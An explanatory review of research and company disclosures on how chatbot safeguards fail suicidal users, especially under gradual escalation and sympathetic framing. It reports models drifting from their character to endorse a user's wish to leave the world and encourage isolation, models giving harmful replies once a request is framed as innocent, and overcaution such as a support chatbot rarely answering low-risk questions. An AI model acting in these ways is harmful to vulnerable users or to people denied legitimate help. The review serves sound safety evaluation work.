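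There is better evidence that models lose track of their instructions. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts at different depths in transcripts, most of them from real psychotherapy. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify which statements contained suicidal thoughts. The models' F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, declined with depth in every model family. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89 per cent of the loss in therapy transcripts but only 38 per cent after text written to undermine the models' safeguards, so the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length.

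The models in that experiment did the job of a conversation-level classifier. If a company replaced a message-level classifier with a language model that reads the whole conversation, the new layer could therefore weaken as the conversation gets longer, as the chatbot does. The clinicians scored 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Although eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at that point, the case for human reviewers here is that their accuracy holds steady while the models' accuracy falls.

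Another possible cause is that the model slips out of its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and recorded the activity in its network. The difference between the average activity for these characters and that for the default assistant is a direction they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its normal character.

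Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama's replies went from cautious to devoted as the user became attached to it, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen promised to be with the user forever, encouraged their isolation and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

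Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations with the same user messages while keeping the model's activity within its normal range on the axis, a method they call activation capping. Llama then treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress, and both models suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that drift caused the bad replies in these conversations, but it is less clear how often drift does harm in emotional conversations generally. The study's broader figures come from models that were told to play a role and then asked a harmful question. The further the role took them from the assistant, the more often they answered the question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. None of the three models was among the most advanced, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

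The same study gives some reason to doubt that a model's earlier replies directly push it further in the same direction. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. A practical question could bring a model most of the way back. Earlier replies may still matter indirectly, by influencing what the user writes next.

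Gradual escalation may therefore work in two ways. In an intense emotional conversation, the model can drift from its character and start to agree with the user's despair. In Peart and colleagues' scripts, nearly every message was a practical request, the sort that keeps a model in character. The models helped with the recipe and ignored the remark about not sleeping. A monitor for drift would presumably not flag this.

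*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as users sent more signals of risk. A person in crisis could feel abandoned as a result.

### Finding harm in a kind reply

A classifier that checks the chatbot's replies has to recognise harm that may not be visible in the words. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) compared several existing classifiers with GAUGE, a signal they take from the chatbot itself. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every word it might use next. GAUGE averages the probabilities of words with emotional associations over the reply and compares the result with a pattern learned from dialogues that people labelled safe or harmful. It needs no second model and adds only 2 to 3 per cent to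 the running time.

The test used dialogues in which the harm depends on context, for instance when the reply ignores a risk. Scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a harmful dialogue above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, scored 0.59, and a prompt telling the chatbot to refuse when a conversation was unsafe scored 0.50. GAUGE scored higher, at 0.67, but this is still poor. A guard model and a written instruction, two layers that many chatbots rely on, were therefore little or no better than guessing on the same kind of dialogue.

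On a separate set of 299 requests unsuitable for children, 97 per cent got past Llama Guard and only 6 per cent got past GAUGE. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the system should have refused every request, so a detector that flagged everything would have let none through. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE may raise an alarm at a supportive sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", and a good crisis reply is likely to contain a few such sentences.

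The test scored each reply separately and didn't track how risk built up over a long conversation, although the paper's subtitle refers to detecting hidden escalation. It also ranked the detectors on their individual results, so it remains unknown whether GAUGE catches the dialogues that Llama Guard misses.

### Eight chatbots in simulated suicidal crises

The largest simulation of finished products is MIRROR-Eval, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations, made up of four general chatbots, the companion app Replika, and three characters on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented personalities. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the chatbots' public interfaces. A language model played six users, from a 13-year-old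 girl to a 68-year-old widow, each at two stages of crisis, either thinking about suicide or explicitly planning it.

GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless or discouraging professional help. A conversation with at least five instances counted as high-intensity harm. GPT-5.4 also rated whether the chatbot had recognised how serious the situation was.

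| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm | Conversations with the risk fully recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85% |
| Replika and the Character.AI characters | 77–93% | 44–58% |

Claude and Grok recognised the risk about equally often, but high-intensity harm was eight times as common with Grok. Across the general chatbots, recognition was only weakly related to safer replies. In one reply, Grok gave a teenage girl the numbers of two crisis lines and told her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. A company that measures its safeguards by how often they detect a crisis or provide a crisis number would have counted that reply as a success.

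In the planning conversations, Grok averaged about 15 harmful instances. Ten of these involved taking the place of professional care or of other people, and only 0.3 involved giving harmful methods or instructions. A classifier that searches replies for dangerous information would find very little in such a conversation.

MIRROR-Eval records only what the user would see, so Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether a failure came from the training, the system prompt, the product design or some other control. In one transcript, however, a separate layer was visible when a content filter on Character.AI interrupted the conversation at turn 18, ten turns after the simulated user had first described behaviour that pointed to a plan. On the next turn the conversation resumed as before, with harmful content and no crisis resource.

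The study doesn't isolate the effect of gradual escalation, because it has no version in which the user states everything at once. Its two stages do show that some products respond better when the danger is more explicit and others don't. Between the thinking stage and the planning stage, GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23 to 10 per cent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 per cent. The judge may have been stricter with the more explicit conversations, though that wouldn't explain GPT-5.5's improvement.

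A chatbot's result in one kind of conversation also does not predict its result in another. Grok 4.3 was the steadiest model in *TAF-MED*, where 24 per cent of its safe conversations later turned unsafe, compared with 96 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that chose Grok 4.3 based on that test would have badly misjudged how it treats suicidal users.

### Simulated users and machine judges

All these results depend on simulated users, and most depend on a language model to grade the replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked both the simulated users and the model grading for VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and four language models did the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected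 by chance, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the models agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.77 to 0.82.

Machine judges therefore agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, at least when they all come from one company and have trained on the same scoring guide. But the judges missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The main judge also agreed with the clinicians less when the user's risk was lower or less openly disclosed, although the groups were small. Such conversations matter most for gradual escalation, and if the judge overlooks the same veiled remarks as the chatbot, the evaluation will not show the chatbot's failure.

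MIRROR-Eval's judge has had less scrutiny. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but separately from the judge's ratings of the conversations. A judge might also favour models from its own maker. This probably doesn't explain Claude's good results, since Claude Sonnet 5 came first with an OpenAI judge in MIRROR-Eval and second with an Anthropic judge in Peart and colleagues' study. A researcher in that study graded 80 of the replies without knowing how the remarks had been delivered, and the grades closely matched the judge's.

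The simulated users in VERA-MH were less convincing than the judges. Clinicians found them mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, and noticed that they repeated themselves. The developers had told each simulated user to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot. The clinicians' impressions matched the instruction only 37 per cent of the time, little better than the one in three expected by chance, so a language model told to be guarded apparently tends not to write like a guarded person.

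Scripts avoid this problem, which is why the comparisons by Peart and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are the most trustworthy evidence on gradual disclosure. However, a scripted user can't react to the model. If the model asks whether something is wrong, the next message is still the scripted one about pasta. A real person might have answered and revealed the danger, or might have been put off by the question and left the chat.

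The length of real conversations is the hardest thing to simulate. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had stopped developing by about turn 15, but that may reflect the limits of simulated users more than how people behave. Someone who exchanges 20 messages a night with a chatbot for three months has a conversation about 90 times as long, possibly with a memory feature that carries notes from one night to the next. Kalinich and colleagues tested some models at depths of up to 1,500 turns, but they inserted a statement into a finished transcript, so the model had no part in bringing the user to that point. Simulations can be used to compare products and show that the same words get a weaker response when they arrive slowly, but not to show how many real users this affects or what happens to a person over three months of such use.

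## Tests of sympathetic framing and of what classifiers measure

A sympathetic context can disguise danger in a single message, whereas gradual escalation spreads it over many. Suppose someone writes, "My friend has started giving away her things. What should I say to her?" The sender is probably a worried friend, but some people find it easier to describe their own situation as somebody else's. Others may say that a question is for a novel or an essay when it isn't. Such contexts make a message look legitimate or deserving of warmth, which could mislead the model and the classifier at the same time.

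### Judging the text or the person

The two layers might fail together partly because developers build both to judge whether a text breaks a policy. A guard model scores whether a message contains or requests something forbidden, and refusal training teaches the chatbot to decline such requests. But the danger depends on the state of the person typing. The question about the friend breaks no rule whoever sends it, so both layers could work as designed, let it through, and miss someone in danger.

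Research on suicide detection also mixes up the two tasks. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, point out that one Korean dataset grades how harmful a post's content is, whereas clinical scales grade the risk to its author, although both are called suicide content detection. A nursing student's exam question can be full of alarming words when no one is in danger, while a person who is in danger can write a fond goodbye that contains none.

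Treating every mention of suicide as a crisis would fail many people with good reasons to ask, such as novelists writing about it, students studying it, and friends who need to know what to say. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports similar errors with medical questions. Two guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98 per cent of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 per cent of harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3 per cent for ShieldGemma.

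The model itself can also be too cautious. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, and six general models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. On the questions with very low risk, Ash gave a direct answer only 5 per cent of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. On the high-risk questions, Ash never answered directly, but GPT-5.1 did 79 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash separated the questions best, answering more than half of those rated low or very low risk and none of those rated high or very high.

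A model can therefore tell risky questions from safe ones to some extent, but the rating applies to the question rather than the person asking it. For example, a student and a person in danger can both ask how many people die by suicide each year.

### What a moderation service measures

Krishnan and colleagues tested how well a commercial classifier reflects a person's risk. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and one of them, the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim, assigned each post to one of four levels:

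- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but shows no personal risk, for instance because a worried friend wrote it (127 posts).
- Ideation: the author has passive thoughts of death or is in serious distress (54 posts).
- Behaviour: the author is actively thinking about suicide and shows signs such as planning (123 posts).
- Attempt: the author describes a past or imminent attempt (212 posts).

They then compared OpenAI's moderation service, which returns scores for self-harm content, with language models that followed a prompt by the same psychiatrist defining the levels. The results use F1, as Kalinich and colleagues did, on a scale from 0 to 1:

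F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Upper two levels against lower two (F1) | All four levels (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| Claude Fable 5 with the clinical prompt | 0.773 | 0.520 |
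| Majority vote of several models | 0.802 | 0.542 |
| Every post placed at the top level | 0.787 | 0.146 |

The last row follows from the number of posts at each level. About two-thirds of the posts belong to the upper two levels, so a service that rated everything an emergency would have scored 0.787, which makes the moderation service's 0.860 less impressive. The moderation service tended towards the highest rating, placing 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the Attempt level.

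The service was also poor at recognising posts from people who were not themselves at risk. Its F1 for the Indicator level was about 0.4, compared with 0.786 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A chatbot that relied on such a score might answer a worried friend with a standard crisis message. The service also gives a separate score for self-harm instructions, which many policies forbid. That score hardly varied with the author's risk, which fits the idea that classifiers measure policy violations.

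The clinical prompt improved the grading, but with it Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the two-way split than a service that flagged everyone, which is possible only if it rated some severe posts as mild. The published score and post counts imply that it did so for between 10 and 124 of the 335 severe posts. For a crisis safeguard, rating a severe post as mild is a worse error than confusing the upper levels with each other.

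Combining models didn't help. The majority vote scored below Claude Haiku 4.5 alone because the other models outvoted it in cases where only it was right. Two more elaborate combinations did even worse, at 0.503 and 0.393. But all of these methods had to settle on one grade, whereas in a chatbot an alarm from either layer can be enough. A service that overrates risk might then make up for a model that underrates it. Krishnan and colleagues did not report how often the two missed the same severe posts.

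Krishnan and colleagues also ran tests on 405 short sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which had nothing to do with suicide. The moderation service's F1 for the two-way split fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. False alarms, which the researchers blame for the drop, can't fully explain it. Flagging all 405 sentences would have scored 0.5, so the service must also have missed at least 24 of the 135 severe ones. Its good result on the forum may have depended on most people there being in serious trouble.

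Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the prompt, so the prompt's advantage partly reflects agreement with its own author. But he wrote it before labelling any posts, and two other psychiatrists who graded 20 of the posts never differed from him by more than one level. The researchers set the cut-offs for the moderation scores by hand, and better cut-offs might have improved the moderation service's results. The forum posts included no ordinary conversations, and people may write differently to a chatbot than on a forum.

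A classifier designed around clinical categories can do much better, at least on its maker's own data. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health company Verily caught 94 per cent of messages about self-harm and flagged 0.4 per cent of other messages. Of two general guardrails meant to cover self-harm, one caught 70 per cent and flagged 17 per cent of other messages, while the second caught 84 per cent and flagged nearly half. Some of the other messages were about suicide, so it was reasonable to flag them.

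### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

Recognising a crisis doesn't guarantee a suitable reply, as MIRROR-Eval showed, so a chatbot's model may not make up for what a classifier misses, even though it interprets language far better than a keyword filter does. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets, one at a time. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or none, then rated the replies on a scale that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped design.

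Outright harmful replies were uncommon, but their frequency varied greatly between models. For messages about self-harm, they made up 1.2 per cent of replies from GPT-5 nano and 17.5 per cent from Grok 4 Fast. All five models were more likely to answer indirect messages and requests for information in a neutral or even instructional way, although models could label the same messages as crises.

In one case GPT-4o mini classified a message about a farewell letter as suicidal. When the same model replied to that message, it treated the user as someone leaving a job and produced a checklist for the office. The example suggests that asking the model separately whether the user might be in danger could catch cases it misses when replying, although this second layer wouldn't be independent of the first.

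The test's steps can fail together because GPT-4o mini labelled the messages, wrote some of the replies and rated all of them. If it missed the meaning of an indirect message when labelling it, the message counted as no crisis, and a plain factual answer could get the highest rating. The study may therefore understate the rate of harmful replies to indirect messages. The error is probably not enormous, since GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts about the labels slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. Averaging the ratings of three model judges, whose errors can be correlated, matched the human ratings of replies less well than using GPT-4o mini alone.

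*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models, all now old, respond to suicidal thoughts that a person never states. A language model had generated the 1,308 test texts from psychological theories and real posts. In one condition, the system prompt included a warning that the user had been struggling with questions of purpose and belonging. A reply counted as suitable only if it went beyond reassurance and encouraged outside support. The warning reduced harmful replies in seven of the eight models, but it also made suitable replies less common in six. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, harmful replies fell from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent and suitable ones from 61 to 34 per cent.

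*InvisibleBench* (2025) found that four models caught an average of 37 per cent of explicit crisis signals and 14 per cent of masked ones, though it used only 17 scenarios and provisional scores from a model judge. It recommends fixed rules for directing users in crisis to help, but such rules, like keyword lists, have little to match when the signal is masked.

Newer models do better at sounding supportive. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 2,001 messages that express distress indirectly, many of them based on Singaporean forum posts. Replies offered emotional support in 90.5 to 99.9 per cent of the cases that called for it, depending on the model and other conditions, but included a clarifying question in only 60 to 82.5 per cent of the cases that called for one.

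The missing questions are a serious weakness when the framing is sympathetic. One message doesn't show whether the friend who is giving away her things exists, but the reply can include both an answer and a gentle question about how the user is doing. This works well for a user who is asking about a real friend, and it gives a user who is in danger a chance to say so. A warm reply without the question may please both users but help only the one with a real friend.

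Tan and colleagues' figures are approximate. Automated profiles, each using 30 examples to imitate one of six practitioners, decided what a good reply should contain, and other models scored the replies. The practitioners often disagreed, and on average only about half of their labels overlapped. Human reviewers may be just as divided about a veiled message.

### Warmth as a separate weakness

A sympathetic context might also affect the model in a way unrelated to policy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly and compared them with the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warmer versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed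 sadness.

The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, probably caused the errors.

Warmth didn't change how often the models refused openly harmful requests. A company that tested only refusals would therefore think the warmer version was just as safe. A classifier on the replies would probably not detect the difference in safety either.

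A system prompt that asks for warmth can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested such a prompt on two of the original models. Errors also rose, though less consistently than after training. A company that trains its chatbot to be warm and also asks for warmth in the system prompt could weaken two layers through one product decision, which would be what engineers call a common cause.

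None of these questions involved a crisis, so the link to suicidal users is an inference. It's plausible because "everyone would be fine without me" is a false belief that a sad person tells the chatbot. But the study gives no evidence that a sad message would make a separate classifier less accurate. A classifier that estimates the user's risk could be a useful backup if warmth is the main problem, but adding a classifier would help much less if it and the chatbot both check only for policy violations.

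### Requests with an innocent purpose

Tests in 2025 found that people could sometimes get past a model's refusals by presenting a harmful request as innocent. Stamatis and colleagues repeated one of these tests with newer models, which responded safely in nearly every run. However, the test had only one scenario about self-harm and one about suicide. Repeating each a hundred times shows only that a model handles those two scenarios reliably.

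In a simpler test, the researchers sent each model ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, recorded the reply, and then gave an innocent purpose for the request. Harmful replies became more common in five of the six general models. The increase ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5 to 45 points for Kimi K2, while GPT-5.2's rate fell from 29 to 23 per cent. The rate for Ash, which was trained on psychotherapy data, rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent.

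The researchers did not test the effect of repeating the request without giving a purpose, so persistence may explain part of the increase. They also tested the models without system prompts or classifiers, and all six general models now have successors. The result shows a weakness in the trained behaviour of models from 2025, but a finished product might have blocked some of the harmful replies.

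### Whether the layers miss the same people

The evidence for each layer comes from different material. The moderation service graded severity poorly on forum posts, the models gave unsuitable replies to single indirect messages, and a warning in the system prompt made replies less harmful but also less helpful. None of these studies ran all the layers on the same sympathetically framed conversations and counted how many got past every layer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, acknowledges that its data may not represent indirect or multi-turn disclosures.

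The closest thing to such a test is Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Ash has a classifier that runs separately from the conversational model and displays crisis resources when it detects risk. A language-model judge identified 800 conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80.

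In 77 of those 80 conversations, the model had given crisis resources by itself, so it missed only about 4 per cent of what the classifier let through. In one conversation, the user had explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier didn't react when the code reappeared, but the model did, apparently because it could draw on the earlier explanation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) likewise found that models became worse at judging suicide risk in Chinese group chats when researchers removed the surrounding messages.

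This is encouraging evidence that a model can back up a classifier, but it doesn't give the correlation between their failures. Calculating φ would also require knowing how often the model failed in the conversations that the classifier caught, which Stamatis and colleagues don't report. The audit also used a language model to find the risky conversations, and that judge could have missed the same veiled messages as both layers.

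As a check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the judge or classifier had decided. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to do so in at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations. That limit is low partly because only 1 per cent of the conversations involved any risk. For those conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 46 per cent, because there were only six.

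Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, and all the users had agreed to share their data. The audit also counted a conversation as a success if the model provided crisis resources, whatever else it wrote. Most importantly, nobody selected the conversations for sympathetic framing. A direct test would need conversations in which users mention a friend, a story or an essay. Clinicians would have to review all of them, including those that no layer flagged.

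## What companies have disclosed about their own safeguards

The audit of Ash was possible because the chatbot's maker had the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more conversations, and since 2025 both have published test results on how their safeguards behave in a crisis and admitted some weaknesses. The companies choose what to publish and define what counts as a good reply, and outsiders can check few of the numbers. Their admissions are more credible than their success rates, since neither company had much to gain by inventing weaknesses.

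### OpenAI's two admissions

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct suicidal users to a crisis line. Classifiers blocked replies that went against this training, with stronger protection for minors, and ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions. The post described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone else.

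OpenAI then admitted that the safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer it was trained not to give. OpenAI also admitted that the classifier had let through content it should have blocked, usually because it underestimated the content's severity.

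The second admission involves two layers, because the classifier exists to block replies that the model shouldn't have written. Whenever it lets one through, both layers have failed. OpenAI had therefore seen joint misses, but independent layers also produce them if there are enough conversations. If a million people in danger used ChatGPT in a week, and each layer independently missed 5 per cent of them, both layers would miss the same 2,500 people.

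OpenAI didn't report whether the classifier underestimates severity more often in conversations where the model's training has weakened, so its disclosure doesn't show that the two failures are correlated. It planned separate repairs: stronger safeguards for long conversations and better thresholds for the classifier. The failures may still be linked, because if the classifier reads only the latest reply, which OpenAI doesn't specify, a long conversation could both weaken the model's training and leave the alarming parts outside the text the classifier reads. A lower threshold wouldn't help much then, because the latest reply would still look harmless.

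OpenAI wrote that the logic for referring users to crisis lines is "built into model behavior". Refusing, responding with empathy and pointing to a hotline therefore all rely on the same training, so these three safeguards can weaken together. For a suicidal adult in August 2025, the "stack of layered safeguards" that OpenAI described was mostly the model and one classifier that checked its replies.

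### How many people are at risk

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Bentley and colleagues put at roughly 1.2 million people. It also estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

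No simulation could supply these figures, and they help explain why a classifier might underestimate severity. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a million messages include 500 that the classifier should catch. If it caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise 450 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that detecting a useful share of such conversations means tolerating false positives. A company that doesn't want to interrupt so many people has a reason to raise the classifier's threshold, which would make it miss veiled messages first.

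The estimates depend on the company's own detection, so they can miss the same cases as the safeguards. The figure for users counts only explicit signs, so it might leave out someone who wrote only "everyone would be fine without me". The same problem affects OpenAI's estimate that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 per cent in real use.

In October OpenAI reported that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. It also reported progress on long conversations, saying its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable on a separate set selected because models were likely to fail on them.

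The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users openly ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so OpenAI's apparent success in largely fixing the first weakness within two months may not extend to less explicit danger. Nobody stated the danger openly in Peart and colleagues' scripts, and GPT-5.5, a later model, nearly always fell short when the worrying remarks were spread out. Both results can be right, because a model can refuse the same explicit request for a hundred messages and still miss signs of danger scattered among ordinary requests, such as a mention of not sleeping from a user who wants a recipe.

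In October 2025 OpenAI also described a router it had begun using to send sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models it considered better suited to them. This could help a great deal once someone's distress is obvious, but if the router doesn't detect anything sensitive, the conversation stays with the original model.

### Notes from earlier conversations

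OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes intended to address gradual escalation. OpenAI trained the model to recognise warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation and to interpret later requests in light of earlier ones. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about remarks from earlier conversations that may matter for safety.

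ChatGPT's safety summaries are notes about earlier conversations that a separate model trained for safety reasoning can write. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, a user might write on Monday about wanting to die, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask for help with a farewell letter to colleagues. By itself, the second request looks like someone leaving a job. A note about Monday's conversation could lead ChatGPT to ask how the user is doing before it starts on the letter.

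| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% better | 16% better |
| Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI doesn't give a starting rate for any of these gains. If "50% better" means that the rate of safe replies rose by half, the original rate could have been anything up to two-thirds, because the new rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The model without the updates would then have failed at least a third of these tests, although OpenAI had reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations seven months earlier. Both sets of tests were deliberately hard. The new ones measured whether the model noticed that earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, which is evidently a different skill from refusing to give instructions.

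The figures don't include a joint miss rate either. In principle, safety summaries should make the layers' failures overlap less, because they give the chatbot information that a classifier reading one message doesn't have. But if someone only hints at danger on Monday, the system may not write a note, and every layer may then treat Thursday's request as harmless. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Those scores cover only the notes the system wrote, not how often it failed to write one when it should have.

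The same month, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults name one trusted person. ChatGPT may alert that person if automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user has talked about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, according to OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). The feature extends an earlier system that alerts teenagers' parents. Human reviewers had become part of the response to self-harm, an important change from August 2025, but they may see only what the automated systems flag. The alerts can also fail, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures in October 2026.

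### A model that did worse in tests but not in use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with a model and adapt to its replies. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in these tests than the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users.

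OpenAI runs its standard safety tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product. If it ran this test the same way, the classifiers could have blocked the extra bad replies in real use, which would be encouraging for layered safeguards. But the simulated users, which OpenAI calls adversarial, may behave unlike real ones. Bad replies may also be too rare for a short online trial to detect an increase, or the online monitoring may miss the same replies as the classifiers. OpenAI said it would investigate. A count of what the classifiers blocked during the trial would help distinguish these explanations.

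The test score is also hard to translate into risk for a person because it measures the share of acceptable messages, not acceptable conversations. If 98 per cent of messages are acceptable and the bad ones fall at random, about a third of 20-message conversations will contain at least one bad message. If the bad messages are all concentrated in the same conversations, only 2 per cent of conversations will be affected, but every message in them will be bad.

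### Anthropic's banner and its tests

In December 2025 Anthropic published a comparable account of Claude. It described the model's training, a public system prompt with guidance on sensitive conversations, and a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner with crisis resources appears.

The banner doesn't depend on the model's reply, so the user can still see a helpline if a long conversation has weakened Claude's trained behaviour. In the ChatGPT of August 2025, the referral came from the model itself. Anthropic's crisis protocol also extends the detection to fiction about suicide and to users who want to help someone else in distress. If a user asks what to say to a friend who is giving away her things, the banner could appear without the classifier having to decide whether the friend exists. This is a sensible answer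 to sympathetic framing, because a banner hinders a novelist or a worried friend much less than a refusal would. But Anthropic gives no figures for how often the classifier misses a crisis or raises a false alarm, and the protocol describes the detection only for Anthropic's own consumer app. An app that another company builds on Claude may have no such banner.

Anthropic tested Claude on single messages that posed a clear risk, conversations of several turns, and real conversations that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly. In the last test, the newer model had to continue each conversation partway through, with the older model's replies presented as its own.

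| Model | Single messages, clear risk | Several turns | Taking over a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The scores measure how often each model responded appropriately. The three models have nearly the same scores on single messages but very different scores in the other two columns. A company that tested only single messages would have had no reason to worry about Opus 4.1. But the columns don't isolate the effect of conversation length, because models also scored lower on the multi-turn test if they failed to ask a clarifying question or were overbearing in offering resources.

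Anthropic says the last test is hard because a model tries to stay consistent with what it seems to have written already. That supports the suspicion that a chatbot's own earlier replies make it harder to change course. The results for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 fit this explanation. But Opus 4.5 did slightly better when it took over a conversation than in the ordinary multi-turn test, so a bad start doesn't keep every model from changing course. The two tests used different conversations, and neither included a version with the old replies removed.

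All these tests ran without the system prompt. Later system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, show that the prompt can affect how safely a model responds. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely addressed these problems and some child-safety problems while the company worked on training for future models. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer exchanges.

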